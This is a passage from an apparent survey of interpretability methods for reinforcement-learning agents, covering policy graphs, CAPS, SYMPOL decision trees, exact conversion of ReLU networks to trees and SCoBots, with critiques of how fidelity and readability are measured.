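A second agent reaches the maximum possible agreement only if it always takes the most frequent action. If it instead chooses at random according to the recorded frequencies, stopping in 70% of visits to the third description, its expected agreement falls to 74%. Two studies could therefore report different fidelity scores for the same graph.

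A new predicate can raise the ceiling. Suppose the agent tends to pass a floor when someone higher up has waited even longer. Someone higher up had waited longer in 10 of the 30 visits, and the agent continued in 9 of those. It stopped in all of the other 20. Adding a predicate for this condition lets the graph match 29 of the 30 decisions, which raises the ceiling to 91%.

Each added predicate can double the number of descriptions, which makes the graph harder to read and leaves fewer recorded visits to each description. If every recorded state had its own description, the highest possible fidelity on the recorded episodes would be 100%, but the graph would be useless for any new state. The test therefore has to use new episodes. Programs can find predicates automatically, but *Intention-aware policy graphs* warns that these predicates may themselves need explaining, for example if "high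 sugar" has an arbitrary cut-off.

We can't tell from the frequencies alone why the agent's actions vary. An agent that stops 70% of the time may be choosing at random, or it may be responding to something the description omits, and better predicates help only in the second case.

### A second agent on cart-pole

Climent and colleagues seem to have reached this limit on cart-pole. They started with ten predicates, such as "pole falling left" and "cart near the middle", and recorded each trained network for 2,000 episodes. The second agent chose the most frequent action in the graph for the current description. In many runs, it dropped the pole or drove the cart off the track.

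The researchers suspected that the network had learned to hold the pole at a steady lean while the cart moved, which none of the ten predicates could describe. They added two predicates for a pole "stuck" to the left or right, and the second agent then did about as well as the network. The printed definitions make these predicates true only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, which should almost never happen, so the program presumably allowed some tolerance. Climent and colleagues conclude that having people judge the explanations may not be enough, since the missing predicates were discovered only when an agent acted from the graph.

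For the main test they trained 105 networks, for between 10,000 and 70,000 steps each, and built a graph for every one. An episode counted as a success if the pole stayed up for 200 steps:

| What chooses each action | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Network | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, picked at random | 72.95% |
| Network or a random action, picked at random | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0.00% |

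Mixing the network's actions with the graph's is a clever test, because conflicting actions should have ruined many episodes, as random actions did. But another competent controller might also pass, even if it balanced the pole differently. Mixing each network with a separately trained one would have shown how much of the 72.95% is due to competence alone.

The networks and graphs had nearly equal success rates overall, but the gap between them also varied with the length of training. The graphs scored above 80% for networks trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, while the networks scored below 80% at every length of training. For the overall rates to be nearly equal, the graphs must have done worse than the networks after longer training. Both gaps are mismatches between the graphs and the networks they are meant to explain.

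All the policies faced the same starting positions, so Climent and colleagues could also compare them episode by episode. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the episodes fall in the same order for both agents and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between network and graph was 0.55 for the pole's movement but only 0.26 for the cart's movement, which the agent controls more directly. They conclude that the graph roughly describes the network's general strategy but may not explain what it does in every case.

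They chose not to compare the two agents action by action, arguing that such coarse descriptions would make frequent differences unavoidable. That is true, but the count would still have been useful as a measure of how often the graph gives the wrong action.

The second agent also uses only the answers to "What will you do here?", so its success is not evidence that the answers to "Why didn't you?" are correct. In the elevator example, "because another car is near" is true only if the agent responds to the other car itself rather than to something that usually accompanies it. Later work, including *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024), applies policy graphs to agents that work together.

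### CAPS

If people choose the predicates first, a poor choice lowers the ceiling. CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), a method from 2022, groups the states first and adds the words afterwards. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, give the fullest account of it. CAPS records up to 500 steps and sorts the states into a tree of finer and finer groups. The sorting also uses the agent's action and its estimate of future reward, so states in which the agent acts alike tend to end up together. CAPS then cuts the tree at the height that minimises

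$$\zeta + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} H(c) + \alpha |C|.$$

C is the set of groups, and ζ measures how badly the graph's arrows predict the agent's value estimates. H(c) is the entropy of the actions in group c, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action there and largest if it takes every action equally often. The last term penalises large graphs. Minimising entropy only roughly favours groupings with a high ceiling, because a group the agent rarely visits counts as much as one it visits often.

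Liu and colleagues measured action agreement over about 2,000 steps and averaged it over ten graphs. The measure comes from *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), which introduced a similar graph of grouped states. On four of five tasks, including Blackjack and Mountain Car, CAPS was at least as faithful as Topin and Veloso's method and an earlier one by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor. On the fifth, Cliffworld, Topin and Veloso's method did better because it nearly memorises the action for each state.

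CAPS labels each group with the predicates that hold in enough of its states. It adds these labels last, so they don't affect the fidelity score. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that the score doesn't evaluate the labels. One label for cart-pole describes the pole as standing up and the cart as on the left or in the middle, moving left or right. That description fits many states, and a reader who picks the wrong group may get the wrong action even from a graph with a high score.

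The user study tested this step. It showed 163 online workers a single frame from Mountain Car and asked which group it belonged to and what the agent would do next. They learned the right group before answering the second question:

| Graph shown | People | Right group | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
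| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract's figures of 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method are for the 20 people in each group who took longest. Without a graph, only one of 33 people got the action right, when guessing among three actions should have given about eleven. The agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive, since high on the left slope it stops accelerating and lets the car roll. CAPS clearly helped people here, but the other two graphs had no verbal labels, so the study can't separate the benefit of better grouping from that of the labels.

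In a second study, students could ask "what if" questions about the agent. According to the abstract, 68.2% became more confident that they understood it, but the tables show an increase for 48% on Mountain Car and 29% on a grid world. The students' confidence is evidence that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful to the agent.

### Scoring risk as well as actions

*xSRL* extends CAPS by giving each group of states two estimates, one of future reward and one of the risk of breaking a safety rule. Two extra networks learn these estimates from the agent's behaviour. The method also covers agents with a separate safety policy that takes over in dangerous states. For these agents, the graph shows which policy is in control.

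The study scored each part separately. Its agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The attack forced the agent to take harmful actions in risky states half the time. The last three rows are agents with different safety mechanisms, and lower is better in the two error columns:

| Agent | Actions matched | Error in reward | Error in risk | Right policy shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.4% | 30.4% | 44.5% | – |
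| Under attack | 42.8% | 39.2% | 43.1% | – |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 59.2% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 27.4% | 48.4% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 25.6% | 62.8% | – |

The ceiling probably explains much of the drop under attack. The record mixes the agent's actions with the attacker's, often in states in the same group, and the graph can't match both. AdvExRL and RRL-MF may have a similar problem, since two policies take turns choosing actions.

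Separate scores also show where a graph does well and where it does poorly. The graph for RRL-MF showed the right policy 94.7% of the time but matched fewer actions than any other graph. However, the main policy made most of the decisions, so always guessing that policy would also have scored well on the choice of policy. The paper's introduction puts the error in risk below 33.5% "even under adversarial attacks", but only AdvExRL's error is that low.

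*xSRL* also tested 270 people, asking what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. With the full graph, participants answered 77.4% of questions correctly for agents with a safety mechanism and 60.4% for unprotected agents under attack, even though the graphs matched fewer of the protected agents' actions. This is possible because people can often tell whether an agent will reach its goal without knowing its next action. With plain CAPS graphs, participants scored 73.7% and 60.4%, so the risk and reward estimates added little.

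### Companion models

Some methods train a companion model to predict something about the agent and build the explanation from its predictions. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one companion for each source of reward. On a small grid, one learned about the goal and the other about dangerous objects, each by the rule

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a'),$$

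where r_c is the reward from source c and s′ is the next state. If a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the method compares the two paths and produces a sentence such as "going down feels safer".

To test faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the danger value from the goal value for each action and picked the action with the highest result. That action matched the agent's 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one of the values was high. The companions therefore contain much of the information needed to predict the agent, but the score doesn't cover the sentences, which come from averages over whole paths. The maximum in the formula is another weakness, because it makes the danger value an estimate of how quickly the agent could reach danger if it tried, not of how likely it is to end up there.

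In a second environment, Crafter, they compared values instead of actions. The companions' combined value differed from the agent's by 3.13% on average, over nine runs of one agent on one map. A small error in values doesn't guarantee matching actions, as the Linear Model U-Tree results showed. On the grid, the explanations seemed to help people predict the agent. Among 81 participants, 86% of those who saw explanations predicted it correctly in both test episodes, compared with 55% of those who saw none.

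*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) explains an agent's action by its expected consequences. For an agent that sets the quality of streamed video, a companion model forecasts how much picture quality, changes in quality and stalling will each contribute to the return. An operator might see, for instance, that high quality would have caused more stalling than the medium quality the agent chose. Fidelity is measured by the error in these forecasts on network conditions not used in training, both for actions the agent took and for alternatives. Patel and colleagues found smaller errors than with two simulation-based methods. The score doesn't show whether the agent chose an action because of its expected consequences, since forecasts could be just as accurate for an agent that doesn't consider consequences.

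Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, draw a graph of estimated causes and effects among the features of a game and the agent's actions. They then predict each action from the features with arrows leading to it:

| Environment | CausalXRL | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| LunarLander | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| PongDuel | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (a strategy game) | 86.0% | 80.3% |

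The test included only cases in which the graph had an arrow leading to the action, so the scores leave out every decision for which the method found no cause. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs should match the agent's behaviour and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. Some arrows may describe the rules of the game rather than the agent. In the full version of the strategy game, one arrow runs from the number of barracks to the number of light soldiers, but barracks produce light soldiers whoever is playing.

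## SYMPOL: a decision tree trained as the policy itself

The surrogates and policy graphs described so far match their agents in between a third and nearly all of the tested states. If a readable policy chooses the actions itself, there is no gap between explanation and agent to measure. SYMPOL trains a small decision tree to be such a policy, using reinforcement learning directly instead of first training a network for the tree to copy.

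### Agreement by construction

When the explanation is the policy, π_E and π_A in the formula for action agreement are the same function. For any state distribution P,

$$F = \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\pi_A(s) = \pi_A(s)\right] = \sum_s P(s) = 1.$$

All three of Bewley's ways of choosing states therefore give the same score, and an adversary can't lower it by forcing the agent into strange situations.

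In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) used this point to argue against post-hoc explanation in general. An explanation that was completely faithful to a black box would equal it, and nobody would need the black box any more. Any explanation that differs from its model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and a user who can't tell which one has no good reason to trust any of them.

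Like *CGXplain*, Rudin warns that a surrogate may rely on different features from the model it copies. For example, tools that predict reoffending usually depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the available data. A surrogate could copy such a tool quite accurately with a rule based on race, even though the tool never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

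Rudin was writing about classifiers, but the argument also applies to agents. It has two weak points. First, it applies only to explanations that give an answer for every input, and a partial explanation can be entirely true. The elevator rule "The car never stops when another car is at the next floor" may hold in every state, even though it leaves most decisions unexplained. Second, an explanation's errors may be predictable. Craven's elevator tree disagreed with its network mainly where the two actions were almost equally good, so a user who knew this could trust the tree in clear-cut cases.

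### Why trees are hard to train

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by following a gradient. The algorithm estimates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the return, then adjusts them all slightly to increase it. This works for a neural network because its output changes smoothly with its weights.

A decision tree's output does not change smoothly as its thresholds change. Suppose a tree splits on whether a passenger has waited more than 30 seconds. Raising the threshold to 30.1 makes no difference for a passenger who has waited 12 seconds or 50, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. For a passenger who has waited 30.05 seconds, the answer switches abruptly from yes to no. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*,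 also point out that an agent's data change as its policy improves, while standard tree-fitting algorithms expect a fixed set of records. Some researchers therefore repeatedly rebuilt the tree from scratch, which is slow and may never converge.

Silva and colleagues used *soft* trees instead, which replace each yes-or-no answer with a graded one:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}}$$

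Here x is the state, β holds a weight for every feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes from no to yes. If μ is 0.7, the tree's output is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the "yes" branch and 30% on the "no" branch. The output now changes smoothly with the parameters, so the tree can be trained using gradients.

It also matters whether the tree learns action values or action probabilities. Silva and colleagues analysed a task with four positions in a row and rewards in the middle two, where the correct threshold is 2.5. A tree learning action values could stall at five thresholds where the updates cancelled out, and only one of them was correct. With action probabilities, the tree had only one such threshold, at about 2.465.

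Soft trees are hard to read, however. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, the paper that introduced SYMPOL, show one for cart-pole. Its first question adds up all four features with the weights −1.14, −0.30, 0.94 and 0.11, and the reader has to follow every branch at once. Silva and colleagues therefore convert the soft tree into a hard one after training:

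1. In each question, keep only the feature with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that it applies to the feature's raw value.
3. Make every answer a plain yes or no.
4. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

Converting soft splits to hard ones can change what the agent does. Suppose a soft split gives one feature a weight of 1 and another a weight of 0.9, with a threshold of 1. The hard version checks only whether the first feature exceeds 1. If both features are 0.6, the weighted sum is 1.14, so the soft split favours the "yes" branch, but the hard split takes the "no" branch.

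Researchers have disagreed about how much converting a trained tree to a hard one harms the policy. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) cites Silva and colleagues as having shown that the conversion need not make the policy worse. Their main result is weak evidence for that, because it compares the hard trees with trees trained in batches, which earned as little as a seventh of the reward, rather than with the same trees before conversion. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports that the converted tree is inconsistent with the trained one and can perform worse.

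### How SYMPOL trains a hard tree

SYMPOL uses a hard tree throughout and makes an approximation only when it computes the gradient. Marton and colleagues write the tree as a sum over its leaves,

$$\pi(s) = \sum_{l} a_l\, L_l(s),$$

where a_l is the action in leaf l, and L_l(s) is 1 if the state s ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. Every question stores a weight and a threshold for each feature, but uses only the feature i with the highest weight:

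$$\text{answer} = \text{round}\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - \tau_i)}}\right)$$

The rounding makes the answer exactly 1 or 0, so the tree that acts is always an ordinary decision tree. The algorithm ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. This trick is called a *straight-through operator*, and SYMPOL also uses it for choosing features.

Suppose the feature's value is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The fraction in the brackets is 0.475, which rounds to 0, so the answer is no. Rounding makes the true gradient zero, but without it the slope with respect to the threshold is about −0.25. Training uses this slope, so if a yes would have led to a better result, it lowers the threshold slightly. After enough steps, the threshold falls below 0.4 and the answer becomes yes.

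The rest of the training is standard and uses PPO, which limits how far a single update can change the action probabilities. A separate neural network, the critic, estimates the return during training, but it never chooses an action, so the tree is still the whole policy.

Training is fragile because a change to the top question can send every state down a different path. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more data between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increase the batch size at the same rate. They also keep the weights for features and leaves small so that the tree's choices can still change. The full method scored 0.99 in their tests. The score fell to 0.87 without the limit on weights, 0.60 without the growing amount of data, and 0.37 without the growing batches. It fell to 0.08 when the critic had the same architecture as the policy.

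In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) prefer copied trees because direct training is unstable and leads to worse performance. The four methods they cite don't include SYMPOL, but SYMPOL's results without these measures suggest that their concern is justified.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL as one use of a more general technique for training trees. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the search for a tree policy as an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. It solves this problem without gradients, using *branch and bound*, which divides up the possible trees and discards any group that provably can't contain the best one. SPOT is about ten times faster than earlier methods of this kind and can handle tasks with many more states.

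### Returns before and after conversion

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with two ways of getting a hard tree by conversion. One copies a trained network into a tree, and the other hardens a soft tree. They trained each method five times and tested each result in five episodes. In the table, the first number in each cell is the return of the trained model in validation, and the second is the return of the final policy in testing. Higher is better:

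| Task | SYMPOL | Network copied into a tree of depth 8 | Soft tree, hardened | Network, unconverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | −79 → −80 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 | −71 → −72 |
| LunarLander | −9 → −57 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 | 256 → 241 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 87 → 94 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 | 95 → 95 |
| Pendulum | −305 → −323 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 | −169 → −191 |

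Hardening sharply reduced the return on cart-pole and Pendulum, and copying did the same on LunarLander and Pendulum. Even without a conversion step, SYMPOL's return on LunarLander fell by 48 points between validation and testing. A drop of that size in another column may therefore have nothing to do with conversion, but the copied tree's 406-point drop is too large to explain that way.

Marton and colleagues summarise these differences with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. The average d is 3.13 for hardened trees, 2.53 for copied trees of depth 8 and −0.02 for SYMPOL, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. The raw returns are more informative, because d can be large even when the difference is trivial. On Mountain Car, copying the network into a tree of depth 5 raised the return from 95 to 97, which gave a d of −2.0. SYMPOL's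 average is almost zero, but it includes a d of 0.47 on Pendulum and −1.04 on Mountain Car, which partly cancel out.

The copied trees learned from only 25 episodes played by the network. This is the plain copying that DAgger was meant to improve on, so it may seem an unfair comparison. But VIPER, which does use DAgger's loop, did about as well at the same depth, with 480 on cart-pole and −169 on LunarLander. (The perfect cart-pole score in the original VIPER paper came from an easier version with episodes of 200 steps instead of 500.)

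On small grid worlds, SYMPOL did about as well as the network. In one with a gap in a wall of lava, it scored 0.953 while the network scored 0.760. Trees suit these tasks because a single split can test whether a certain object is in a certain square. Trees trained to copy a network also did well on several of the grids, including DoorKey.

SYMPOL's trees for the control tasks averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, out of a possible 255. Pruning removes only questions whose answer is already settled, for example by an earlier question, so the pruned tree takes exactly the same actions.

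### Reading a SYMPOL tree

DistShift is a grid world in which an agent has to get past lava to a goal in the top right corner. An agent trained with SYMPOL solved it, but the tree showed that the agent did so by keeping an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and by avoiding lava. It had not learned to look for the goal, so Marton and colleagues inferred that it would fail if the goal or the lava moved.

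The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. In one test, it walked straight past the goal. Other types of policy failed in the same way, but the researchers would have had to design the right test to discover the flaw in those. They retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava in random positions, and the new tree, which has seven decision nodes, solved the altered task. The first node checks whether the goal is immediately to the agent's left.

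This shows why agreement on every state distribution is useful. A surrogate fitted to the original layout would have had no records from the altered ones, so its score would not have applied to them.

### Every policy agrees with itself

A fidelity of 1 is still no achievement, because any policy, including a neural network, agrees with itself. If we printed the elevator network's 980 weights and called the printout an explanation, its action agreement would be 100% on every state distribution. The printout would fail as an explanation because nobody can read it, but fidelity doesn't measure readability.

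The hardened trees in the comparison are another example of this. They were the smallest trees, with 16.5 nodes on average, and each has a fidelity of 1 when it controls the agent, but they performed very poorly. Marton and colleagues write that because conversion loses information, we can't be sure we are interpreting the policy. This is true only while the soft tree or the network controls the agent. Once the converted tree takes over, it is the policy, so the conversion lowers return but not fidelity. Marton and colleagues measured only return, so their results don't show how often the converted trees chose different actions.

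It is therefore misleading to compare a white-box model's 100% with FIPE's 89% in StarCraft II as if both were experimental results, because only FIPE's score could have been lower.

When an exact tree is too large to read, people will rely on a summary of it, and the summary needs its own fidelity score, as ReShap's shortened trees did. For example, the main rule in one of SYMPOL's trees for Mountain Car is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. This rule gives the correct direction of the push but leaves out its strength, which depends mostly on the car's position.

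Cutting a tree down to a readable size raises the same problem. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their method runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, deletes the least visited ones and runs the tree again. It keeps the change only if the return stays above a limit. These are some of the steps for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power:

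| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

Returns varied by roughly 100 points or more from episode to episode, so the dip at 116 leaves may be partly chance. The 32-leaf tree could replace the original with a modest loss of return. Ringer and Tokic didn't measure how often the two agree, so it is unknown how well the 32-leaf tree would explain the original. A limit on return also does little to protect branches that deal with rare emergencies, because deleting such a branch doesn't lower the return if no emergency occurs in the test episodes.

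### Exact trees for neural networks

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong has exceptions. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any input, each unit is therefore either on or off. Once we know which units are on, everything the network computes is a weighted sum of the inputs. A decision tree can reproduce the network exactly by testing whether each unit is on, one unit at a time.

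*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and a single hidden unit that outputs x₁ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The scores of its three actions are 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's output, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The third score exceeds 0.001 only when x₁ does, so the entire network is equivalent to the rule "take action 3 if x₁ > 0.001, otherwise take action 1". This rule is a readable post-hoc explanation that is correct in every state.

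Rudin says that in such cases the original model was interpretable all along, but this doesn't cover larger networks, whose exact trees can be impossible to read. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, prove that any fully connected ReLU network with a single output has an equivalent tree, and extend the method to several actions. The depth of the tree equals the number of units. The tree for a ReLU network with 20 hidden units, as many as the elevator network has, could need about a million (2²⁰) branches, and each test would involve all the inputs.

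Chang and colleagues make the trees smaller by leaving out branches that no input can reach. If the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed, tree size grows only polynomially with layer width. But the exponent rises with the number of inputs, so the method suits tasks with few features. They converted each of their networks for Mountain Car, which has two inputs, and cart-pole, which has four, in under a minute.

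Exact trees are useful for proofs even when people can't read them. Farooq and Iqbal bound the error in applying a proof about a tree to a network. The bound grows with the rate at which the two disagree, which is zero for an exact tree, so whatever holds for the tree also holds for the network. Chang and colleagues found that checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. Checking the tree is still slow, however. For a Mountain Car network with one hidden unit, checking a whole run at once took more than 60,000 seconds when the run was longer than 38 steps. Checking the equivalent tree, which has three leaves, took that long when the run was longer than 64 steps.

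*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends exact conversion to networks that process images and sequences. To save memory, the algorithm builds only the branches that the training examples use, so an unusual input may require a new branch. The researchers acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, and summarise them by scoring the importance of each feature. LIME and methods based on Shapley values gave different scores for the same networks, partly because "importance" can mean several things. A list of scores also doesn't let a reader work out the network's answer.

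*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods for finding a smaller model that behaves exactly like the original, and for related tasks. Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, but programs for solving them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

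Orfanos and Lelis use exact conversion in a more practical way. They train a small policy network alongside a large critic, then translate the policy network into an if-then program and use that program as the policy. The network is as easy to train as any other, and the conversion loses nothing. On several control problems, the programs did at least as well as those found by direct program search, and often much better. The drawback is that each condition still combines several features.

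### Measuring readability without readers

Fidelity doesn't measure how readable a policy is, so readability needs its own measure, usually the number of nodes in the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that a person who wants to know the action in one state reads only one path through the tree. They divide simulatability into how hard it is to work out one action and how hard it is to read the whole policy.

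A model that is quicker to read in full can take more work to trace for a single action. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only 10 comparisons to find an action, but reading the whole tree means reading 1,023 comparisons. A small network with four inputs, two layers of four units and two outputs has just 50 parameters to read, but working out any action takes 40 multiplications.

Kohler and colleagues estimate the first part by how long a computer takes to choose an action, and the second by the size of the policy in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one simple operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same score regardless of size, because the computer's shortcuts for handling many numbers at once hid the differences.

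They applied this to about 40,000 policies copied from trained networks, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. Trees were easier to read than networks when judged by computing time, but networks could be easier to read than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. No type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise between readability and return was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong.

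The measures are easy to run and repeatable, but indirect. Kohler and colleagues support them by showing that they agree with earlier user studies, not by testing people on these policies. The measures also ignore whether feature names are meaningful, since a computer checks "feature 12" as quickly as "pole angle", though a person learns far more from the second. The unnamed features in SILVER's tree for Ms. Pac-Man would therefore not worsen its score.

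### What readable policies cost in return

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must always be less accurate. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and reading the models led to data corrections that helped much more than the choice of algorithm. DistShift is a similar case in reinforcement learning, because reading the tree showed what was wrong with the training.

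The evidence on agents is more mixed. Ringer and Tokic compared networks with the trees copied from them, before any pruning:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 236 | 262 |
| Mountain Car | −102 | −101 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −174 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
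| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees roughly matched the networks on most of the simpler tasks, but their return was 44% lower on half-cheetah and 54% lower on Walker2d, two simulations of running or walking robots. The features in both tasks have clear meanings, such as joint angles, so meaningful features aren't enough to avoid a loss. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused it. But on LunarLander, the tree did much better than its network.

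Results on LunarLander also depend heavily on the form of the tree. SYMPOL's trees, with 55 nodes on average, scored −57, far below the 200 that counts as solving the task. In *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), VIPER scored above 200 but needed more than 1,300 leaves. A tree with only 32 leaves scored higher because each of its tests could combine all eight features. Its 31 tests contain about 280 numbers, so the tree is compact, but each test is harder to understand. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree tested one feature at a time and scored 206 with 32 leaves. They used the continuous version of the task, so the comparison with SYMPOL is loose. Still, their result suggests that copying a network into a large tree and then pruning it can compete with training a small tree directly.

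Whether a readable policy "solves" a task also depends on the score threshold researchers choose. Kohler and colleagues found fairly readable policies that solved half-cheetah with a threshold of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network scored. On the submarine game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, none of their copied policies reached the threshold. These policies included small networks as well as trees, so trees alone don't explain the failure. The number of features in the state was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute an action.

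Even for the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues gave the policies a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image. An agent that receives only the screen image needs another component, usually a neural network, to produce that list, so the tree is no longer the whole policy.

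## SCoBots and other hybrids of neural networks and readable rules

SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) combine a neural network that finds the objects on the screen with a readable tree or set of rules that uses those objects to choose an action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and tested them on nine Atari games.

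### Three stages from screen to action

A SCoBot chooses each action in three stages:

1. An object detector finds the objects in the latest frames and lists the properties of each, such as its type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions turn this list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A person can add functions, or remove objects and relations that seem irrelevant.
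3. A decision tree or rule set picks the action from the relations.

In Pong, the detector finds the positions of the ball and the agent's paddle. The fixed functions might then compute that the ball is 20 pixels above the paddle, and a rule such as "go up if the ball is more than 5 pixels above the paddle" would move the paddle up.

The relations are fully readable because they are ordinary arithmetic. The object detector is only partly readable, since anyone can read its list of objects but not how the network produced it. The tree is readable too, but SCoBots don't learn it directly. Delfosse and colleagues train a small network to choose actions from the relations, then use VIPER to copy that network into a tree. If the tree plays the game, it is faithful by construction, like SYMPOL's trees, but it explains only what the agent does with the list of objects.

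In the main experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects' positions from the game's memory, replacing the neural detector, so the scores show what SCoBots can do when detection is almost perfect. A person chose the relations and added extra rewards in some games. With this guidance, SCoBots scored higher than a network trained on the screen image in seven of the nine games. The extra rewards explain part of this result. On Skiing, SCoBots without guidance did no better than the image network. The image network was also a weak benchmark on Kangaroo, where it scored 790, while the same training algorithm scored 13,297 on an older version of the game.

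Removing the relations reduced the performance of the trees in six games but of the networks in only one, because a network can compute distances itself.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree for Pong, they found a previously unreported flaw. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle's position may be more reliable than the ball's.

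To test this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of networks trained on the screen image. Importance maps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks seemed to be playing for sensible reasons. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but nobody could tell from them that the agent would miss the ball when that paddle was hidden.

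The tree copied a different network with different inputs, so it did not explain the image networks. It supplied a hypothesis about them, which the experiment tested. The test isn't conclusive for the image networks, because their training had never included a screen without an opponent, and the unfamiliar picture might have caused even an agent that tracked the ball to fail. Many agents also fail in a second version of the game, which avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball.

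In ordinary play, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle would make nearly the same moves as one that follows the ball, so a high agreement score would not have distinguished them. After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

### INTERPRETER: editing a tree over objects

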